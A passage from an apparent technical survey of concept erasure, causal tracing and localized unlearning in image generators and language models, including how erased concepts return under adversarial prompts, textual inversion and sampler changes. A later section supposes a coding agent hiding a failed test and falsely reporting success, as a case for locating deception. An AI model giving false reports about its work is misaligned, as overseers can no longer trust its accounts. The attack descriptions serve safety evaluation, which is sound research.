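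### What breaks when the picture is a sequence

Some image generators work much like language models. Liquid, which adds 8,192 image tokens to a language model's vocabulary, represents a 512 × 512 picture as 1,024 tokens, each a code for part of the image. At every position, softmax turns each possible token's score, or logit, into a probability. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant at each position, so the contrast works on them directly.

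To see the effect, suppose a model has reached a patch of sky in the harbour picture and its vocabulary has only three tokens: swirling sky, plain sky and cloud. The concept is Van Gogh's style, and η is 1.

| Token | Logit without the prompt | Logit with the prompt | Target logit | Probability with the prompt | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling sky | 1 | 3 | −1 | 84.4% | 3.5% |
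| Plain sky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.4% | 25.9% |
| Cloud | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.2% | 70.5% |

The target logits are (1, 1, 1) − [(3, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1)] = (−1, 1, 2). The probability of swirling sky falls from about 84% to 3.5%, well below the 33% it has without a prompt. Cloud rises to 70.5% only because the prompt made it unlikely. The objective therefore favours whatever the concept makes less likely, rather than just returning the model to its ordinary behaviour.

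This arithmetic assumes that both sets of logits describe the same point in the same picture. But if the model generates one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two soon show different things. Position 300 might be sky in one and a ship's hull in the other. Suppose the run without the prompt gives (0, 0, 4) at that position because its picture is full of cloud. The target becomes (−3, −1, 8), which puts over 99.9% of the probability on cloud, almost entirely for reasons unrelated to Van Gogh. Shakibania and colleagues found that this divergence damages the generator before the concept is gone. On Liquid, the pictures broke down well before the Coca-Cola brand disappeared from them.

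A direct copy of ESD has two further weaknesses. ESD trains on one denoising step at a time, which covers the whole picture, but the nearest equivalent in a sequence model is one token position, which covers about a thousandth of it. The usual loss for a sequence model also rewards only one token as correct, so in the example it would count plain sky as wrong and cloud as right, although plain sky has a probability of 26% in the target.

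The first attempt to deal with such problems was EAR, which Fan and colleagues built for the image generator Janus-Pro. In their direct test of ESD, erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts that used the word "naked". Their objective has ESD's form, but a substitute prompt without the concept replaces the empty one:

$$\epsilon_\theta(p_{\text{tar}}) \leftarrow \epsilon^*(p_{\text{sur}}) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon^*(p_{\text{tar}}) - \epsilon^*(p_{\text{sur}})\bigr]$$

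Here ε is the sequence model's internal prediction instead of noise, *p*_tar is a prompt with the concept, and *p*_sur is the same prompt with the concept replaced. Fan and colleagues sum the loss over a window of neighbouring tokens before each update, and ignore windows where the loss is small because those parts of the picture probably don't contain the concept. The best window was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Their published window loss measures only the distance to the substitute prompt's prediction, so it is unclear how much of the subtraction they use in practice.

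EAR worked well on churches, where a classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 11%, and on Van Gogh's style, where it fell to 8%. EAR was less effective on nudity, where the share of 1,539 prompts that produced it fell from 57.7% to 24.8%, and image quality suffered badly. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of a reference set (lower is better), rose from 25.37 to 50.42.

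### Repairing the contrast

OBLIVIATE, the method of Shakibania and colleagues, changes all three parts of the naive version. First the teacher writes a complete picture from the concept's prompt. The teacher then goes through that same sequence of image tokens twice, with the prompt and without it, and the difference gives the target at each position *k*:

$$z_{\text{target}}^{(k)} = z^*(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[z^*(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z^*(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

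Here *z** are the teacher's logits and *x̂*₍<ₖ₎ are the tokens it has already generated. As in ESD, both predictions are now made from the same partial image. Without the prompt, the teacher tends to drift towards something more neutral, even when the partial image already contains the beginnings of an unwanted one. The contrast is therefore largest where the prompt contributes most to maintaining the concept.

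Because each position attends only to earlier ones, one pass over a finished sequence can predict the token at every position, and OBLIVIATE trains on all of these predictions at once. On Liquid, single-token updates with a shared prefix had erased nothing after 40 steps, while full-sequence updates began to work within 20.

The last change replaces the single correct token with the whole target distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's distribution matches the target and grows as they move apart:

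$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{target}}^{(k)} \,\Vert\, p_\theta^{(k)}\bigr)$$

In the three-token example, the student now learns the probabilities 3.5%, 25.9% and 70.5% instead of the single token "cloud". Shakibania and colleagues argue that this matters more for images than for text, because many image tokens would look much the same if swapped, while words often tightly limit what can follow.

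The hardest test for nudity was Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get around concept erasure. OBLIVIATE cut the nudity detection rate for Liquid from 91.58% to 3.15%, while the model's FID rose only from 14.24 to 15.41. On Janus-Pro, where a direct comparison with EAR was possible, OBLIVIATE cut the rate from 55.79% to 1.05%, compared with 11.58% for EAR. OBLIVIATE left the FID almost unchanged at 12.31, whereas EAR raised it to 31.63. EAR did slightly better on a different set of attack prompts. Neither test used attacks built specifically against the edited models.

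The ablations support the three changes to different degrees. Switching from the KL loss to single correct tokens on Liquid raised the FID from 15.41 to 23.24, but detection rates moved by only one or two percentage points and improved slightly on one benchmark. Matching distributions therefore mostly preserves image quality and has little effect on whether the concept disappears. The evidence for the shared prefix and the full-sequence updates is striking but limited to a demonstration with one brand on one model.

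The erasure strength η needs tuning for each model and method. On Emu3-Gen, raising η from 1 to 2 cut detection on Ring-A-Bell from 11.57% to 5.26% but worsened the FID from 15.33 to 25.62. Janus-Pro worked best at an η of about 10, and ELM used 500, so values don't transfer reliably between models or methods.

The wording of the concept mattered even more. Erasing Coca-Cola from Emu3-Gen with the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" left a detection rate of 4.14%, but a detailed description of white script on a red background left 91.19%. For nudity, the longer prompt worked better. The single word left an average detection rate of 27.78% across four benchmarks, while a list of related terms left 4.76%. The objective removes what the prompt describes, so a broad concept needs a broad description. Dangerous biology is surely broader than nudity, which may be why thousands of passages were useful in the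 language version.

Gore was much harder for OBLIVIATE to erase than nudity. The detection rate for gore on Janus-Pro fell only from 94.74% to 77.83%. Erasing more object classes at once also worked less well, with the average detection rate rising from zero for one or two classes to 47.56% for five.

### Errors that grow from coarse to fine

Another family of generators also works in sequence, but each step produces a whole picture at a higher resolution than the last. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to erase concepts from one of these generators, Infinity, and ran into a similar problem. At each scale separately, they first matched the student's prediction for a prompt containing the concept to the teacher's prediction for a neutral prompt. Each scale depends on the coarser ones before it, so small errors accumulated until the pictures collapsed.

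The solution was again to give both models the same context. Zhong and colleagues gave the student tokens that the frozen teacher had already produced, so an error at one scale could not affect training at the next. Tokens from the concept's prompt helped somewhat, but tokens from the neutral prompt worked much better because the student then only had to learn to ignore the concept's name when generating an otherwise ordinary picture.

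OBLIVIATE makes the opposite choice and uses the unwanted picture as its context. Once a student has learned to avoid the concept, its context during generation will be mostly harmless, so training on neutral tokens resembles its later use. Training on unwanted pictures teaches the student to stop producing the concept after it has begun to appear. Which is better probably depends on the model and on the failure a developer most wants to prevent, and a comparison on one model would be useful.

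The form of the subtraction also matters. Zhong and colleagues found that ESD's target often made Infinity's pictures collapse even with the shared context. In their nudity test, ESD cut detections of ordinary body parts such as feet from 112 to 2, while their own method left 57. They attribute the collapse to subtracting predictions in a probability space. In the three-token example, subtracting probabilities instead of logits gives swirling sky 2 × 0.333 − 0.844, or about −0.18, which is not a valid probability. Subtracting logits and then applying the softmax always gives a valid distribution. The collapse is therefore evidence against one way of adapting ESD to discrete tokens, and OBLIVIATE's results suggest that another way works.

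Even so, sharing the context may not be enough to make ESD competitive on these models. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also saw early errors compound, and they adapted ESD to use a shared context. On a larger Infinity model, their adaptation cut nudity detections only from 211 to 144, compared with 82 for the method of Zhong and colleagues.

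In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a common place to intervene rather than a common training objective. They argue that methods based on noise prediction cannot apply directly to generators that don't predict noise. Their method instead removes the concept's direction from the value vectors through which attention layers read the prompt, while the model runs. They report that this works on diffusion models of two designs and on sequential image generators. They are right about ESD's literal formula, but the underlying contrast between two log-probabilities doesn't require noise prediction. Their method also depends on being able to tell the prompt's value vectors from the rest, which is easier in an image generator than in a language model that takes its own output as input.

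### The generation process or the kind of data

The trouble could arise because the model generates its output in sequence or because the output is an image. Comparing the cases separates these two explanations.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated revision of the whole output | ESD works as derived | A related objective works on masked diffusion models |
| Output written in sequence | A direct copy fails, and a repaired version works | ELM works, with passages on the concept and other texts to preserve |

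Neither sequential generation nor image output alone can explain the failure, because ELM succeeds on ordinary language models and ESD succeeds on Stable Diffusion. These results don't show that the combination is to blame, because ELM never used the version of the method that failed on images. ELM takes its passages from a fixed collection, so the expert, novice and unprefixed runs all use the same text. It also trains on every token, and its target is a whole distribution. Its cross-entropy loss differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student, so the two give the same updates. OBLIVIATE's repairs gave sequential image generators roughly the setup that ELM had from the start.

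The contrast needs two predictions about the same unfinished output. ESD gets them from one half-finished image and ELM from one passage. The generation process seems to matter mainly because it makes it easy to break this requirement by generating two separate sequences, which diverge further with every token. A diffusion method that compared predictions about two different half-finished images would presumably fail as well.

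The kind of data seems to have a smaller effect, since training Liquid with single correct tokens as targets damaged its pictures. ELM's published ablations don't include that version, so it is unknown whether it would damage text as much.

A shared context can also reveal the concept being erased, as the remaining case in the table shows. For language models that fill in masked words, *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains the model's prediction of the answer when the question is visible to match its prediction when the question is hidden. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, point out that any answer words left visible can still reveal the content to be forgotten, so they hide the whole answer as well. The same problem could in principle affect any method whose "without the concept" prediction is based on text or image tokens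 that already contain the concept.

On present evidence, the objective transfers well, but the training procedure needs care each time. ELM and the image methods are still hard to compare because they differ in their strengths, preservation terms and tests, among other things. Liquid would allow a cleaner experiment because it generates both text and pictures with the same weights. Researchers could train it on separate prefixes, on single positions and on single correct tokens, once for a concept in prose and once for a concept in pictures. If separate prefixes ruined the prose as quickly as the pictures, the generation process would be responsible, whereas if only the pictures broke down, the cause would have to be the data.

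## Whether a concept has a location that can be edited

An erasure objective specifies what a model should produce in place of a concept, but not which weights to change. Gandikota and colleagues chose different layers to edit for an artist's name, nudity and dangerous biology. If researchers could find where a model stores a concept, they could edit only that part.

The hope of removing a concept by editing one location combines three claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A concept has a causal site if activity in one part of the model largely determines whether the concept appears. An edit there is precise if it leaves other concepts intact, and lasting if the removed concept doesn't return under adversarial prompts or further training.

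### Corrupting the input and restoring one state

Causal tracing is the best-known way to look for a concept's location in a model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it for language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
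2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The model then computes everything after that as usual.

If the right answer comes back, the restored activation carried information that mattered. The indirect effect of an activation *h* on the probability of the answer *o* is

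$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 after the noise. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.301, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.300, about a third of the probability lost to the noise. Researchers often restore five or ten adjacent layers at once, which makes the location less exact.

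Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

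Tracing shows that a state can restore part of an answer in a damaged run. It doesn't show that the model needs that state or has no other way to produce the answer.

### One state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the procedure to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt about a house in the style of Van Gogh, they added noise to the vectors for the artist's name and then restored one layer at a time. They measured the result with the CLIP score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for the caption, because a picture has no single correct next word. They traced the denoising network and the text encoder separately, for objects, style, colour and action.

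In the denoising network, a design called a U-Net, many different layers could restore the concept, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could bring back style but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers mostly made little difference, which surprised the researchers. The result is odd because the prompt enters the picture only through cross-attention. This is probably because they restored one layer at a time, while the other cross-attention layers still received the corrupted prompt.

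The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only one state mattered for all four attributes: the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh". The method carried over from language to images, but it found a state in a different kind of layer and much nearer the input than in GPT-2 XL, although CLIP's text encoder also processes text from left to right.

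Basu and colleagues used this site for an edit that takes less than a second. They change only the layer's output matrix, from *W*₀ to

$$W_{\text{new}} = \Bigl(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here *k*ᵢ is the matrix's input vector for a prompt containing the concept, and *v*ᵢ is the original matrix's output for a replacement, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The number λ controls how strongly the edit keeps the weights close to their original values.

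If *k* has length 1 and λ is 0.25, the edit moves the output for "Van Gogh" 80% of the way to the output for "painting". It doesn't change the output for an input at right angles to *k*, but an input whose cosine with *k* is 0.3 receives 30% of the same shift, even if it represents a concept nobody meant to change. The precision of the edit therefore depends on how much the vectors for different concepts overlap at that layer.

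On styles and objects, the edit achieved CLIP scores comparable to those of fine-tuning methods and ran about 1,000 times faster. The same edit at any of the eleven later self-attention layers did not remove the concept from the images, so tracing correctly predicted where this edit would work. The site's position probably helps, since changing the text encoder changes the conditioning embedding that the denoising network uses at every step.

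Nudity was harder to remove without degrading other images. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that the edit cut the nudity rate on a set of risky prompts from 24.81% to 7.09%, but also lowered the average CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.273. When they instead trained the first block to push its own activations towards random vectors, the nudity rate fell to 0.75%, but the CLIP score dropped severely, to 0.187.

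Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to early layers representing simple components that many concepts share, which later layers combine into a full meaning. Their remedy still changes only the first block's weights but sets the training target at the last block. A developer can thus change weights in one part of a model while specifying the desired result in another. Because FLUX also uses a CLIP text encoder, they could put the edited encoder into FLUX without further training.

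### New architectures, new locations

Only some text encoders have this single state. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models and found no such state in SDXL or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different encoder, T5. Tracing the denoising networks didn't help much either, since about 5% of SDXL's layers had a causal effect and DeepFloyd's had no strong site.

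They therefore used a different experiment, LocoGen, which gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two or three receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the style disappears, those two or three layers control it. Causal tracing searches for one layer that can restore a damaged picture, whereas LocoGen finds the layers through which a concept enters an undamaged one.

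| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder | Cross-attention layers that control style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Yes | Two, starting at layer 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | A larger CLIP | Yes | A few, starting at layer 8 |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | No | Three of 70, starting at layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | Depends on the prompt |

People who compared pictures made with and without the intervention confirmed that the chosen layers changed the intended attribute in 92.58% of cases. So failing to find a site with one method doesn't mean that none exists.

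In DeepFloyd, a concept can have a location and still be hard to edit there. LocoGen found layers that controlled "the British monarch" and others, six layers further on, that controlled "the President of the United States". But a closed-form edit at these layers didn't work well. The edit changes only the vector for the subject's last token. In T5, DeepFloyd's text encoder, every token attends to every other, so later tokens that the edit doesn't change also carry information about the subject.

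Size may be another obstacle. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, observe that closed-form edits to cross-attention are weaker in SDXL, which has 340 million key and value parameters, than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 19 million. An established edit of this kind lowered SDXL's CLIP score for Van Gogh's style (here multiplied by 100) only from 33.81 to 33.56. Their version, which sets most of the cross-attention weights to zero and concentrates the change in the rest, lowered Van Gogh's score to 30.00. But Picasso's score fell further, from 34.06 to 27.85, so an edit that uses few weights isn't necessarily precise.

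Diffusion transformers, which replace the U-Net with a stack of transformer blocks, needed a more general signal for locating concepts. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a concept's words contribute to the image through attention in each block, then checked the highest-scoring blocks by giving them a neutral prompt. Most concepts were concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in the model SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α. Locations also differed within a category. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's style required withholding it from around twelve.

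This signal is quick to use but imperfect. An exhaustive search over runs of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α found a slightly better place to intervene, lowering a measure of style by 0.081 compared with 0.070 for the attention-based choice, but it took about 28 times as long. For unlearning, Zarei and colleagues trained only five of the 28 blocks. This erased styles about as well as training the whole model and did less harm to other concepts, but it cut training time by only 15–20%.

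### Layer, scale and position together

Generators that build a picture from coarse to fine add another dimension. A concept might enter at a certain layer, but only at some resolutions and in some parts of the picture. LoCo, the method of Jiang and colleagues, therefore scores every combination of layer ℓ, scale *s* and position *p*:

$$\text{Score}_{\ell,s,p} = \Bigl\lVert \Bigl[\sum_{j \in I} a^{1}_{p,j}\, v^{1}_j\,;\;\ldots\,;\;\sum_{j \in I} a^{H}_{p,j}\, v^{H}_j\Bigr] \Bigr\rVert_2$$

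*I* is the set of prompt tokens that name the concept, *a* is the attention weight from the position to a token, and *v* is that token's value vector. The formula concatenates the contributions of the layer's *H* attention heads and takes the length of the resulting vector. An attention weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 5 contributes 3, while a weight of 0.8 on one of length 0.5 contributes 0.4. A high score therefore requires both strong attention to the concept's words and large value vectors for those words. LoCo averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the top 5% of combinations.

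There are two ways to use the resulting map. One involves no training: at the chosen combinations, the model reads a neutral prompt instead of the original. The other is to fine-tune, but to learn only from the chosen combinations. (Training on errors caused ESD-style methods to break down in these models, so LoCo borrows Zhong and colleagues' remedy of a shared context.)

On the 8-billion-parameter version of Infinity, fine-tuning cut nudity detections from 211 to 75 over 4,703 prompts. The method without training cut them to 55, but at a much higher cost to ordinary pictures, as the FID shows. To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through an image-recognition network and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of its internal features for each set:

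$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

With a single feature, the second term is the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the generated ones, the FID is (5 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. A low FID means the two sets look alike overall, but the score doesn't measure whether each image matches its caption.

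The original Infinity model had an FID of 29.32 on everyday captions. Fine-tuning raised it only to 29.90, but the training-free method raised it to 52.42, presumably because the neutral prompt also removes information the model uses to generate harmless pictures. The training-free method's lower nudity count therefore doesn't make it the better edit.

The ablations show what each dimension adds.

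| Where training applies | Nudity detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 211 | 29.32 |
| Whole model | 82 | 30.14 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.21 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.24 |
| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 |
| Selected layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.90 |

Only the full combination beats training the whole model, and the margin is small. LoCo also adds a training term that keeps unrelated concepts stable, so its location map may not account for the whole gain. The clearer advantage is that training takes six minutes instead of 35 and uses 40 GB of memory instead of 65.

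Comparing an intervention with equally large ones elsewhere gives stronger evidence for a causal site. Intervening at the top 5% of combinations lowered the CLIP score for the target concept from 0.284 to 0.185 and left the background score almost unchanged. Intervening at the bottom 5% had practically no effect, while intervening at a random 5% lowered the target score only to 0.252 and damaged the background. Knowing the site also helps attackers. Jiang and colleagues hid brand logos in 10% of the training images. When they trained the whole model, it put a logo in 4.2% of new pictures, compared with 51.5% when they trained only at the relevant combinations.

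### Locating a fact and editing it in a language model

Meng and colleagues tested their own tracing result by editing a middle feed-forward layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's output matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k*\* represents the subject, say the Space Needle, and the value *v*\* leads the model to a new answer, say Paris. The edit is

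$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to protect what the matrix returns for them. The formula guarantees that the new matrix returns *v*\* for *k*\*. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after an edit, up from 22.2%.

A successful edit may not confirm that tracing found the right place. Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at layers where tracing finds more of the fact, using ROME at nine layers of GPT-J on 652 facts that the model recalls correctly. Edit success had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect at layer 6, the usual choice, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only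 to 94.8%.

One reservation about this result is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Even when the editing task was redesigned to resemble tracing as closely as possible, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

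This may be because the residual stream is additive, so an edit at layer 6 can write a new answer strongly enough to outweigh an old one from layer 17. ROME finds *v*\* by searching for a vector that produces the new answer, and such a vector may exist at many layers.

The edit to Stable Diffusion's text encoder instead replaces a layer's output for "Van Gogh" with the same layer's output for "painting", which would change little at a layer where the two outputs hardly differ. This may be why tracing predicted the best layer in one case and not in the other. If so, the results differ more because of the edits than because of any difference between images and text. Researchers could check by trying both kinds of edit at every layer of one language model.

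Researchers still use tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original results on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and edits layers 3 to 10. It also compares eight candidate bands of layers directly, which is a safer way to choose which layers to edit than tracing.

### Localized unlearning

ROME replaces one answer with another, whereas unlearning has to remove knowledge without supplying a particular substitute, so the choice of location could matter more for unlearning. The evidence is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing the regions chosen by localization.

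*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that reads images and writes text. Training the feed-forward layers with the highest causal effects made the model forget people's identities while keeping most of its other knowledge. Training random layers made it forget identities only as its other knowledge collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong peak in causal effect, but training them barely made the model forget identities. So even where localization helps, a high causal effect is not enough to identify a good place to edit.

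For broader capabilities, Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, use a more demanding test than tracing. They pair a hazardous prompt *x*_h with a harmless one *x*_b on the same topic, and swap the activations of one module at a time in both directions:

$$C_l = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h_l^h \leftarrow h_l^b)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_b;\, h_l^b \leftarrow h_l^h) - s(x_b)\bigr]$$

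The score *s* is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer to a hazardous question. The first term is high if the score depends on the module's usual activation, and the second is high if that activation can raise the score in a harmless context.

On this measure, the top 20% of modules accounted for between 47% and 58% of the total effect in three models. The effect is unevenly distributed, but about half of it comes from the other 80% of modules. A developer who edited only one small part of the model would leave many of the modules that contribute unchanged.

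Their unlearning method, LOCUS, edits the selected weights while avoiding changes in directions that matter for other abilities. It lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B on WMDP's three hazardous subjects from 62.1% to 38.9%. The model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests, compared with 87.4% when the researchers trained the whole model to a similar level of forgetting. An existing method that acts on representations kept 94.0%, with slightly less forgetting. LOCUS restricts both the location and direction of the changes, so these comparisons don't show how much the location alone contributes.

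The size of the edit mattered too, and most of the precision in that model came from keeping the edit small. Editing 1% of the parameters reduced the score to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general performance. Editing 5% added only 2.4 points of forgetting and lowered general performance to 91.8%.

### Whether the right location makes an edit last

Testing whether good localization leads to lasting removal is hard because nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a fact. Comparing one localization method with another shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the location in advance. They further trained two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change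 only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them.

The researchers then tried to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but the methods mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers supplied the true location, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details well and resisted those attacks.

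This is the best evidence that precision and permanence can go together, but it is a favourable case, because ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a known 5% of the weights, and phone numbers are much simpler than the ability to plan a cyberattack. With LOCUS, which has to estimate the location, the capability returned more slowly than after whole-model training, but enough fine-tuning still restored part of it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as one input to the decision about how to intervene.

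### Tracing what an agent does

Causal tracing suits facts because the outcome is a single word whose probability researchers can measure. An agent may spread deception or misuse of a tool over many sentences and actions. These behaviors also have no obvious subject to corrupt with noise, and the relevant information may come from the user, a file or the agent's own earlier text.

The paired test of Das and Roy would be easier to adapt than the original form of tracing. Researchers could prepare two transcripts in which a coding agent's program has failed a test, with instructions that give the agent a reason to hide the failure in only one of them. Swapping activations between the two would show which parts of the model change the probability of a false report. It would be harder to show that the same parts matter in other situations, since the controlling layers in DeepFloyd differed even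 between two heads of state.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the top 5% of locations overlapped, as a share of all the locations in either set. The overlap averaged 83.7% for the same visual concept under different prompts and 4.4% for different concepts. The same measurement could help check whether "deception" has a location in a language agent. If it does, the locations for false reports about failed tests, deleted files and missed deadlines should also overlap heavily. If each kind of false report has its own location, a developer who edits one has little reason to expect the other kinds to stop.

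## Whether suppressing a concept removes it

When an edited image generator no longer produces images in Van Gogh's style on request, ordinary prompts can't show whether the ability is gone or just unused, so researchers have built other ways to test for the concept.

### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a meaningless prompt such as "asdf hjasfk", so a coherent picture with no dog in it is weak evidence that an edited model can no longer draw dogs. Lu and colleagues describe two things an edit might have done. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides generation. The model can still readily produce pictures of dogs, but the word "dog" no longer leads to them. In destruction-based removal, the prompt guides generation as before, but pictures of dogs have become so improbable that the model produces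 something similar instead.

They used seven methods to erase ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table below compares four of these methods. UCE is a closed-form edit of the cross-attention matrices, and ESD-x is the version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and then trains the model to resist them.

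Each test helps the edited model produce the suppressed concept in a different way. Textual inversion leaves the weights unchanged and learns an embedding for a made-up word that stands for the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt. In diffusion completion, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The noise test adds extra noise after every step and keeps the best of several pictures.

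| Share of pictures a classifier recognized | UCE | ESD-x | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept, ordinary prompts | 4.4% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Erased concept, textual inversion | 71.2% | 65.9% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Erased concept, UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 21.0% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Erased concept, completion after 5 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Erased concept, completion after 10 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
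| Erased concept, added noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 52.2% | 52.8% |

On ordinary prompts, all four methods appear to remove the concept. When the prompt uses a learned word instead, a model edited with UCE draws the concept at almost the unedited model's rate of 78%, while with STEREO the rate stays near 6%. But models edited with STEREO or gradient ascent draw unrelated concepts much less reliably than one edited with UCE.

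In these results, the loss on unrelated concepts wasn't proportional to the reduction in recovery of the erased concept. ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, cut recovery by textual inversion to 31.8%, about half the figure for ESD-x, while its score on unrelated concepts was 70.4%, less than a point lower. The larger drop in that score came with the further reduction in recovery from ESD-u's level to STEREO's.

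STEREO is weakest when the edited model completes an image that the unedited model began. The unedited model sets much of the layout in the first ten steps, and the edited model then produces the erased concept in about a fifth of cases. Those first steps partly explain the result, but a model edited with gradient ascent produces the concept in only 3.2% of cases from the same starting points, so the unfinished image isn't enough on its own.

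Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in a masked part of a picture. The published accuracy for this test is misleading because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the unmasked part, which still showed the concept. Accuracy therefore stayed between 61.7% and 69.1% for every method, against 77.7% for the unedited model. The CLIP score inside the mask separates the methods better. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

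Sometimes changing the sampler is enough to recover an erased concept. With a deterministic sampler, the edited models produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With a standard random sampler, the classifier found it in 17% of pictures from models edited with UCE and 20% from those edited with ESD-x. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof of why noise can have this effect, but the proof assumes that the edited model still holds a weak trace of the concept, so it isn't evidence that the trace exists.

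The division into avoidance and destruction is rough. One method fine-tunes the model towards the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way. Textual inversion succeeded against it in only 6.2% of cases, but the edited model still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against another method, RECE, in 7.2% of cases, but textual inversion succeeded in 58.2%.

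Textual inversion can overstate or understate how much of a suppressed concept remains in a model. Its inventors designed it to teach generators new objects from a few pictures, so some of what it recovers may come from the test rather than the model. A low score may reflect damage to the model rather than removal of the concept, because a model that draws unrelated objects recognizably only half the time will probably draw a recovered one badly too.

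### Recovery without words

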